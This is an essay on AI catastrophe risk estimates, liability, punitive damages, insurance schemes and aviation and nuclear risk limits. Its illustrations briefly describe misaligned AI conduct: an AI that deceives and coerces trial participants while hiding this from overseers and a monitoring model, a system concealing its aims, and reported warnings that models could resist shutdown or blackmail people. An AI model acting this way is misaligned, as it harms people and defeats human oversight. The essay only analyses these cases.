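Philosophers call a modern version of the problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Price considers this as an objection to his own principle that worse outcomes deserve attention at lower probabilities. He agrees it is reasonable to worry that the principle might forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities count, but replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from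 tiny".

He is right about the published figures. Even the skeptics' median estimate in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was 0.12%, or about 1 in 800, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Jones's budgets strengthen the reply because the loss they are based on is large even without counting trillions of future people.

Still, the reply depends on the stated probabilities being roughly right, which skeptics of p(doom) dispute. A particular policy can also reduce a substantial risk by only a tiny amount. If the risk is 10% and a research grant removes a hundred-millionth of it, the case for the grant depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing catastrophe. Gowers avoids this problem by supposing that mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, but his whole argument depends on that figure, which he offers only as a hypothetical.

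Even a finite loss can dominate an expected-loss calculation if it is large enough. Suppose a government faces a 50% chance of $1 billion in AI fraud, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack and a 0.1% chance of the $800 trillion catastrophe. The expected losses are $0.5 billion, $10 billion and $800 billion. The catastrophe accounts for about 99% of the total, although its probability has the least evidence. Changing that probability from 0.1% to 0.2% nearly doubles the total, while years of research on fraud would barely change it.

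How to count the deaths is also disputed. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that their view would justify accepting less risk.

### Rules that need no exact probability

Some uses of a probability require less precision than others. Rowe and Beard point out that a cost-benefit analyst or an insurer needs an accurate figure, but that someone setting priorities may only need to know which of two dangers is more likely. Groups that want to work together may need only an upper or lower bound that they all accept.

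A decision-maker can therefore use a range of probabilities. If the whole range lies above the break-even probability, the policy is worth its cost, even if people disagree about where in the range the probability lies. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, a loss of $8,000 trillion at $1 million a life. The $100 billion policy then breaks even at 0.0125%. The medians from the adversarial collaboration, 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the skeptics, are both well above that, so both groups could support the policy if they agreed that it would remove 10% of the risk.

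Ranges often straddle the line, as LEAP's do in the first example, and then they don't settle the decision. People also misread them. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. Officials may reduce such a range to a single number, or conclude that they can ignore the danger because so little is known about it. Rowe and Beard argue that an upper bound as high as 7% is a reason to give the danger more attention.

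*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, regardless of probabilities. In the example, it means rejecting the policy, although people usually expect maximin to favor caution. The policy removes only a tenth of the risk, so the worst result is the catastrophe either way, and adopting the policy adds a $100 billion cost. Under maximin, making a disaster less likely doesn't count in a policy's favor unless the policy rules the disaster out completely. Rowe and Beard identify a related flaw in ranking dangers by their worst outcome. Two dangers that could each kill everyone rank equally, even if one is a million times more likely.

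The *precautionary principle* is the rule that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof it is coming. A stronger form requires anyone who wants to use a new technology to show first that it is safe. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions already choose which mistakes to avoid. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse.

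Precaution works well when one mistake is clearly worse than the other, but delay can also kill people. If AI would halve the death rate, as in one of Jones's scenarios, more people would die every year without it, and the principle gives no way to weigh those deaths against a chance of extinction. The stronger form would also stop nearly every new technology, since nobody can prove that something new is harmless.

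*Robust choice* means choosing a policy that does acceptably well in every plausible scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. One way to compare options is by regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given scenario than the best option for that scenario. In the first example, the regret is $36 billion for adopting the policy if progress is slow, and $700 billion for rejecting it if progress is rapid. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore adopt the policy, and doesn't need to estimate how likely either scenario is.

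The result depends on which scenarios are on the list. Adding one in which the policy backfires badly could reverse it, and so could removing the rapid-progress scenario. Some people would restrict governments to policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That protects against wasted effort, but it rules out any policy that fails this test in the mildest scenario, however much good it would do in the others. By the same logic, governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if the risk is high.

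For AI, the list of scenarios is also bound to be incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ignorance. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. For instance, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does before they know how often a new drug will cause it. In the second, "radical uncertainty", people can't even list the events. Carpenter and colleagues place advanced AI in this second category, where a policy that does well in every listed scenario may still fail in one that nobody thought of.

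The remaining option is to gather more information before deciding. The scenario-writing and underwriting that Carpenter and colleagues propose would do this, as would trials that measure how much a safeguard helps. Society could also delay the technology while it learns. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if its harms are irreversible. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's growth model to allow a pause before AI is deployed. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases in which some pause was better than none.

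If the government in this example gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, adopting the policy now has an expected gain of 0.2 × $700 billion − 0.8 × $36 billion, or about $111 billion. If it could first learn which scenario it faced, it would adopt the policy only under rapid progress, and its expected gain would be $140 billion. That information is therefore worth up to $29 billion if it arrives immediately, but may be worth less if the government has to wait for it.

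If finding out takes years, the delayed policy may prevent less harm. If the delay halves the policy's benefit under rapid progress, from $800 billion to $400 billion, the expected gain from waiting falls to $60 billion, and the government should act now. Waiting is better only if the delayed policy would keep at least 82% of its benefit.

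## Liability and insurance for harms too large to pay for

A government can also make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and let them choose their own safeguards. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a reason to buy any safeguard that prevents more damage than it costs, and officials don't need to know which safeguards those are. But this incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is able to pay, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Lawyers have therefore proposed charging companies for the risk before any harm occurs, but the right charge depends on the same unreliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

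### What a court can collect

*Tort law* lets people sue over most private wrongs other than broken contracts, from car accidents to defective products. The plaintiff usually has to prove *negligence*, meaning that the defendant caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and very risky even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

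A plaintiff who wins normally gets *compensatory damages*, which are meant to make up for the injury. Courts can add *punitive damages* to punish and deter, but usually only for malice or recklessness.

Liability and insurance do not work for an *uninsurable risk*, the risk of a harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion, so the company responsible would go bankrupt and most of the victims' families would get nothing. If humanity went extinct, there would be no plaintiffs or courts to enforce liability.

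Weil illustrates the effect on incentives with a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million per life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, so the bet is bad for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $1 million and taking the bet is in its financial interest.

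In its October 2026 filing to sell shares, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warned that catastrophic AI losses could be beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

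### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil would collect the money while the courts still work and the company can still pay. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the company would owe compensation for the harm it did and punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages of a single plaintiff:

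S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected loss from uninsurable outcomes. The jury should use the estimate that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have made when training or deploying the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
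- EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and the weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so the expected uninsurable harm, N, is $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm, so if all the injuries have the same elasticity, each receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

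The elasticities matter when injuries have different causes. Suppose the system's deception harmed 50 of the participants, with an elasticity of 1, and a mistake in a dosage table harmed the other 50, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6. Each victim of the deception would get about $33 million and each victim of the dosage mistake about $7 million, but the total would still be $2 billion. A company therefore couldn't save much by fixing only faults like the dosage mistake. However, a company that prevented every compensable injury would pay no punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

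### Testing the formula

The 200-to-1 ratio depends entirely on the jury's estimate of 0.2%. If the jury estimates 0.002%, N falls to $20 million, each plaintiff gets $200,000, and the ratio is 2 to 1. Published estimates of AI catastrophe differ by more than a factor of 100, so two honest juries that heard different experts could reach either result.

Weil's example also assumes that the trial was certain to hurt people. Suppose the chance of the $10 million harm was only one in ten when the company deployed the system. The expected compensable harm, CT, is then $1 million. Each plaintiff's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each gets $200 million, and the total award is $20 billion.

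A $20 billion award is ten times N, but it is the right amount for deterrence. Nine times out of ten nobody gets hurt and the company pays nothing, so it expects to pay $2 billion only if the award in the tenth case is $20 billion. With a $2 billion award, it would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Weil defines CT as expected harm but then writes that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system actually did. The two are the same only if the harm was certain. A jury that used the actual harm would undercharge the company, and would undercharge it more the less likely the near miss had been.

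Using the right definition creates another problem, because $20 billion is twice what Weil says insurers will cover. If a near miss has probability q, the award must be N / q, and the company must be able to pay it. If N is $2 billion and the company can pay at most $10 billion, q must be at least 20%. A company with $1 trillion could pay even if q were as low as 0.2%.

Extinction is much harder to charge for. A one-in-a-million chance of it, valued as before, makes N $80 billion. At one in 80,000, N is $1 trillion, so the damages would take everything a trillion-dollar company owned even if a near miss were certain. A p(doom) of 10% covers all AI systems together, but if 1,000 systems shared it equally, each would carry a risk of about one in 10,000, eight times the largest risk such a company could pay for in full. People who put p(doom) near 10% should therefore expect the formula to bankrupt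 a company at its first near miss. The threat of bankruptcy would deter companies, but no more strongly for a risk of one in ten than for a risk of one in 10,000.

### Objections and replies

One legal obstacle to punitive damages on this scale is the requirement to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil admits plaintiffs could rarely do in AI cases. He argues that state courts have the power to drop this requirement, and legislatures certainly do.

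The other is the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which a state legislature can't remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few ratios above single digits would be acceptable. Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people who were not part of the lawsuit. Nearly all of N is possible harm to such people, so Weil would have to persuade courts that his award is a price for risk and not a punishment.

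A second objection is that juries can't estimate N. Weil expects each side's experts to disagree in front of the jury, as in other technical cases. He also gives the jury a narrower question than p(doom), which is what the developer should have thought about the risk from one system. Tests of that system could help. If they suggest a 5% chance that it could carry out some catastrophic plan, and a 4% chance that it would if it could, the probability of catastrophe by that route is 0.2%. Adding up the probabilities for the routes that people have thought to test gives a lower bound on the system's total risk.

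His most important reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate of how large the risk is. Regulators need that estimate to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong. A jury would decide after the harm, when it would know how the system failed.

The reply is right about timing, but a jury's advantage is smaller than it sounds. Weil wants N to reflect what the developer could have known beforehand, so the failure itself shouldn't raise the estimate, though it can still show which dangers to examine and what the developer overlooked. Regulators also need less precision than juries. To adopt a rule, they may only need to know that the probability is above the break-even level, whereas N rises in proportion to the probability, so a jury whose estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 gets the award wrong by the same factor.

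Weil told Filan that inaccuracy in individual awards is acceptable as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. That works if juries' errors are independent, but the same few experts would probably testify in most of these cases, and averaging doesn't remove an error the experts share.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula for punitive damages that doesn't require a probability estimate. Damages would increase by a set rule for each item an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the rule arbitrary and thinks many items, such as whether a system was improving itself, don't have a yes-or-no answer. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

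Weil largely concedes the objection that there may be no near miss before the disaster. If developers and their insurers are confident that a system will either behave well or fail catastrophically, they will never expect to pay. He sees no strong reason to think this likely, but a system that can hide its aims until it could succeed is one of the main worries of people with a high p(doom). Weil also accepts that tort law handles some harms badly even when the courts work. For example, if one company publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and the competition makes another company careless, nobody could hold the first company liable.

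### A p(doom) as expert testimony

In American federal courts, an expert can give an opinion only if the judge finds the expert qualified and the opinion relevant and reliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the leading case on reliability, judges examine the method behind the opinion, including whether anyone can test it and its error rate, which nobody can give for predictions of extinction.

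A federal judge considered such estimates in March 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Musk's side had hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist prominent in the debate over AI risk, as an expert witness. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* describes the motion.

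OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell put the risk at 1–3% a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. That compounds to between 10% and 26% over the decade. Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed. Russell had been cautious in his deposition. When asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction, he called it "the right question". He said he didn't know where the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% figure came from, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange.

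In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of Russell's four opinions: that AI is powerful, that it presents substantial risks unless people learn to control it better, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if not adequately addressed, because it relied on extinction probabilities that Russell didn't adopt as his own, and an expert can't simply repeat what others have said outside court. She also found that the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed the value of unsupported probabilities as evidence.

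The same order allowed a damages estimate that also rested on judgment. Musk's expert estimated that 50–75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI attacked the figure as unreliable, but the expert stood behind it and tied it to facts such as Musk's share of the early funding, and the judge found his explanation adequate. By that standard, an expert who adopted an estimate and defended each step, as Carlsmith does with his six premises, would have a better chance of getting it admitted than one who listed famous people's guesses.

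The ruling has limited reach because it came from one trial judge in a dispute about a charity's promises, where the size of the extinction risk hardly mattered. The Associated Press's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that she told the lawyers at the trial, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." In a case under Weil's formula, the probability would be one of the main facts in dispute, so the judge would have to admit some evidence of it or dismiss the claim.

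### Foreseeability and recklessness

A company's own statements about risk can also be evidence of what it knew. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Punitive damages usually require more, such as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk.

The hearsay problem that kept other people's probabilities out of Russell's testimony might not apply here. Federal rules let a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's work and was made while they were employed there. Evan Hubinger's post giving a probability above 10% would probably qualify in a suit against Anthropic, since he leads alignment science there. Jacob Coxon's resignation post is less likely to qualify, because the judge in the Musk case excluded as hearsay a former OpenAI executive's posts about leaving.

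Hubinger's estimate would still prove little about a particular accident. He called the risk from present models low, and the defense would quote that if a present model had done the damage. A plaintiff could make more use of his remark that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, especially if the company later released a superintelligent system without such a plan.

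Anthropic's IPO filing, another source of such evidence, has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, that victims could sue, and that the company's insurance might not be adequate.

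Companies have to disclose material risks to investors but don't have to put probabilities on them. A warning protects the company against shareholders who later claim they weren't told. A third party injured by the technology could cite the same warning to argue that the company foresaw the injury. The warning would be modest evidence, since companies list nearly everything that might go wrong, but it would make it hard for a company such as Anthropic to claim that it had never considered the risk.

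Using such statements in court may also discourage people from making them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, of Yale Law School, argues that liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because records of careful testing also show what they knew. A company that never tested for a danger can more easily deny having known about it. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that governing AI through liability alone is partly perverse, and that government or neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

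### The Hand formula

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, described negligence as a comparison of three quantities. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the amount of the reduction. This is the break-even test of cost-benefit analysis, except that a court applies it after the accident.

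In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety regimes against a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns show the cost of each regime plus the expected loss, first for everyone and then for the company alone if it is strictly liable.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for everyone | Total for the company |
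|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected damage, so failing to move is negligent under the Hand formula. This would hold even if all the probabilities were five times too high. A court can therefore reach a sound verdict with a poor estimate if the precaution costs much less than the damage it is expected to prevent.

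But a strictly liable company would choose the basic regime, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that negligence is the better rule. A careful company can avoid liability altogether under negligence, so it has more to gain from extra precautions.

By his own numbers, the gain is small. If the court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company pays $50 million for it and no damages, which is less than the $60 million it expects to lose under the basic regime. If the court insists on the comprehensive regime, as the Hand formula requires, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so it will keep the basic regime. It would need to have about $30 billion to lose before it chose the comprehensive regime under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability. How much the company has to lose matters more than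 which of the two rules applies.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether a company that took every known precaution can be found negligent. Weil says it can't, because a court couldn't identify a precaution the company failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is large, just as it can be negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit over a model's misbehavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. OpenAI, for example, has defended a case over a teenager's suicide by arguing that it took reasonable steps and tested thoroughly.

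A p(doom) can't serve as P in the Hand formula, because it doesn't measure how much of the risk a particular precaution would remove. If P were 10% and L were $80,000 trillion, any precaution costing less than $8,000 trillion would look mandatory, including never building the system.

### Pricing without a loss record

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A company could deploy a system only if it could afford a policy or show that it had enough capital of its own. A cautious insurer could therefore block a developer who thinks the risk is negligible, and developers would pay for the risk before any accident happened.

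Car insurers set premiums by multiplying the frequency of past claims by their average size, then adding their costs and a profit. Nuclear insurers had no such record in 1957, so they formed a pool to share the risk and limited cover to $60 million per plant. They have since kept part of each premium in reserve and returned it to plant owners about ten years later if the industry's losses were low, which partly corrects for premiums that were too high. Terrorism insurers add up the property they cover near a likely target and estimate what a bomb there would cost, as the US government's exercise did for an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Both nuclear and terrorism insurers can limit their losses without knowing how often the disaster will happen.

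AI insurers could limit their losses the same way, but the price would then be a poor guide to the probability of a claim. Suppose an insurer sells a single $10 billion policy, and keeping that much capital available costs it 5%, or $500 million, a year. If the yearly chance of a claim is 0.1%, the expected claim is $10 million and the premium is at least $510 million. If the chance is 1%, the premium is at least $600 million. A tenfold increase in risk therefore raises the minimum premium by less than a fifth. An insurer could use the same capital to back many independent policies, but a fault in one widely used AI model could produce claims on thousands of policies at once.

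An insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit. Under a policy with a $10 billion limit, it pays the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion, and after human extinction it pays nothing. A safeguard that prevented only extinction therefore wouldn't lower the premium. Compulsory insurance can make developers more careful about disasters that insurers could survive, but it reduces the risk of larger ones only to the extent that the same safeguards also help prevent them.

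Insurers have so far been more interested in smaller harms. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave generative AI claims out of ordinary business policies.

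### The state as insurer of last resort

When private insurers can't cover a risk, governments often do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy the insurance that was available, capped their liability, and left the public to bear most of any loss above the cap. After the September 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress set up a program in 2002 that now pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's own share, up to $100 billion a year in total.

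Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the state will be exposed to the losses whether or not it sells insurance, because it can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. It might as well charge for the protection, but the fees have to reflect the risk. The fees the government charged nuclear plants didn't. It multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

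Under Trout's scheme, any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. They would be asked, for example, how likely a given disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power.

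Since nobody can check the answers, Trout would pay respondents through the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, psychologist Drazen Prelec's method of rewarding answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts say that a risk is above 1%, but the group predicted that only 15% would, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so experts who answer honestly can expect their answers to be more common than the group predicts. If enough of the others are honest, an expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too.

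Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, because they would pay the fees. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, make sure most respondents were independent, and fine anyone who colluded. The revenue would help pay for safety research, with more public money going to projects that many developers chose to support.

Trout prefers this to Weil's plan because punitive damages for risks that never materialized would be a major legal novelty, suitable near misses might be hard to find, and courts' estimates would be improvised and inconsistent. A developer facing a distant and unpredictable verdict might also decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. A fee on each training run gives developers a much clearer signal and doesn't depend on a near miss happening first.

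These advantages are real, but they don't make the probability estimate more accurate. The Bayesian Truth Serum is a way to get honest answers, and most of the experts who disagree about AI catastrophe are probably honest already. If they share an error, the fee will reflect it. Trout also recommends making the fee depend on computing power. This is close to the mistake he finds in the nuclear fees, because two companies can train equally large models with very different levels of care. Weil likewise told Filan that taxes on AI should fall on misalignment rather than size. Trout's fee would avoid the problem only if the experts judged each developer separately.

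Trout notes that a government couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either, and he accepts that the scheme is therefore a tax rather than insurance for the largest risks.

Weil objects more strongly to copying Price-Anderson, because capping a developer's liability removes the incentive he is trying to create. Having the public cover losses above a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but if it is meant to prevent the disaster, the developer should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe and can write rules that require it, whereas nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Trout's fees would partly answer the objection to a cap, because developers would pay for the extreme risk in advance, though only for as much of it as the survey found.

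Legislatures have adopted neither plan. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI prove their claims. That year the US Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Supporters of the moratorium wanted to prevent a patchwork of state liability laws, while Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warned that it would leave a regulatory vacuum. The Senate removed it from the bill in July. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt and disclose safety protocols, but not to buy insurance. Most of the liability bills that Ramakrishnan describes address harms that have already led to lawsuits, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots.

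## Numerical risk limits, from reactors and aircraft to AI

Lawsuits and fees let a company decide how much risk to take, as long as it can pay. Aviation and nuclear regulators leave it less choice by setting a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability of a stated harm, and expecting the manufacturer or operator to show that its design stays within that limit. Published estimates of AI catastrophe are hundreds or thousands of times higher than these limits, but they are hard to compare directly because the aviation and nuclear limits use different units and cover different harms. Neither regulator relies on the number alone.

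### One in a billion per flight-hour

The American aviation limit appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers. The guidance classifies failures of an aircraft's systems by how much harm they would do. A "catastrophic" failure would kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less.

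The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight-hours and guessed that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. It concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible fault was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

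1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the figure of 100 as assumed "arbitrarily".

The limit therefore applies to one way of losing one aircraft during one hour of flight. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 such faults, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, its chance of a catastrophic failure is about 1 in 3,300 a year. The FAA also states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate.

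Under another rule, at least as important, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. A manufacturer therefore normally can't get approval by calculating that a vital part will break only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to show this. A calculated probability below one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

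### The British nuclear limits

The draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives two risk levels for each kind of harm. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the corresponding levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for each site.

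Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the 2014 edition, which the draft would replace, ONR explains that operators can refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and that this disproportion must be greater when the risk is higher.

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stop asking for improvements when a plant's risk is down to one in a million, a figure that people often misquote as the nuclear safety limit. The level that a plant should not exceed is a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000. This upper level has no legal force of its own, because the law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and doesn't mention a number. A plant above it can keep running for a time if its operator shows that no practicable improvement is available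 in the short term. Otherwise ONR considers shutting it down.

According to a consultation paper from ONR (2026), the new edition will rename its "numerical targets" as "risk indicators", to make clear that inspectors use them to decide where to look. The final text is due by the end of 2026. The levels are also under political review. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government should define how much risk is tolerable, instead of leaving it to individual regulators, and ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine how regulators and industry interpret the present levels. Britain has measured reactor risk for decades but is still debating how much of it to accept, a question that better measurements can't answer.

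### The evidence behind a claim of compliance

No manufacturer can fly an aircraft long enough to show that a failure occurs less than once per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, it would need about three billion flight-hours without the failure to be 95% confident. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Manufacturers instead measure how often each part fails and use those rates to calculate the risk for the whole system. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of its two flight computers, and each fails about once in 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. The same fleet flies 32,000 hours in about four days, so engineers can soon check the failure rate of a single computer.

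As with reactor pumps, a shared cause such as a fire or a design error could disable both computers at once, and the FAA expects manufacturers to look for such causes separately. It also warns that component failure rates are rarely precise. Manufacturers have to err on the side of caution to allow for that uncertainty, and be more cautious still when a system is too new for its data to be checked against experience.

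Some systems are too complex to test exhaustively because engineers can't list every state they might enter. For these, the FAA accepts evidence that the developer specified, built and checked the system as rigorously as the harm its failure could cause warrants. This evidence concerns the quality of the work and doesn't yield a failure rate.

In a few areas the FAA does not use probabilities. It doesn't consider it feasible to estimate how likely pilots are to make mistakes. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability test, because evacuations have too many possible causes for their probability to be calculated. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or show that the equipment itself is reliable. Even a regulator with far better data than anyone studying AI therefore uses a more direct requirement when a probability would have no good basis.

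British nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. Under the 2014 edition, operators should check their models against experience or experiments where possible, and collect data on component failures throughout a plant's life. Inspectors should avoid arguments about refining a calculation until it just meets a target, because a slightly different number doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. Operators of the most hazardous plants must also plan for severe accidents that they themselves have assessed as highly unlikely. The new draft adds that inspectors may concentrate on the harm a plant could do when that harm is great or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

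### An AI estimate in the same units

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Taking exactly 10%, and assuming the same risk every year, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

or about 1.2 in a million per hour. The table compares this with the published levels.

| Level | Harm it covers | How many times higher the AI estimate is |
|---|---|---|
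| 1 in 10,000 a year (ONR, unacceptable above this) | Death of one member of the public | 105 |
| 1 in a million a year (ONR, broadly acceptable below this) | Death of one member of the public | 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year (ONR, unacceptable above this) | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more | 1,050 |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour (FAA) | One type of catastrophic failure on one aircraft | 1,200 |

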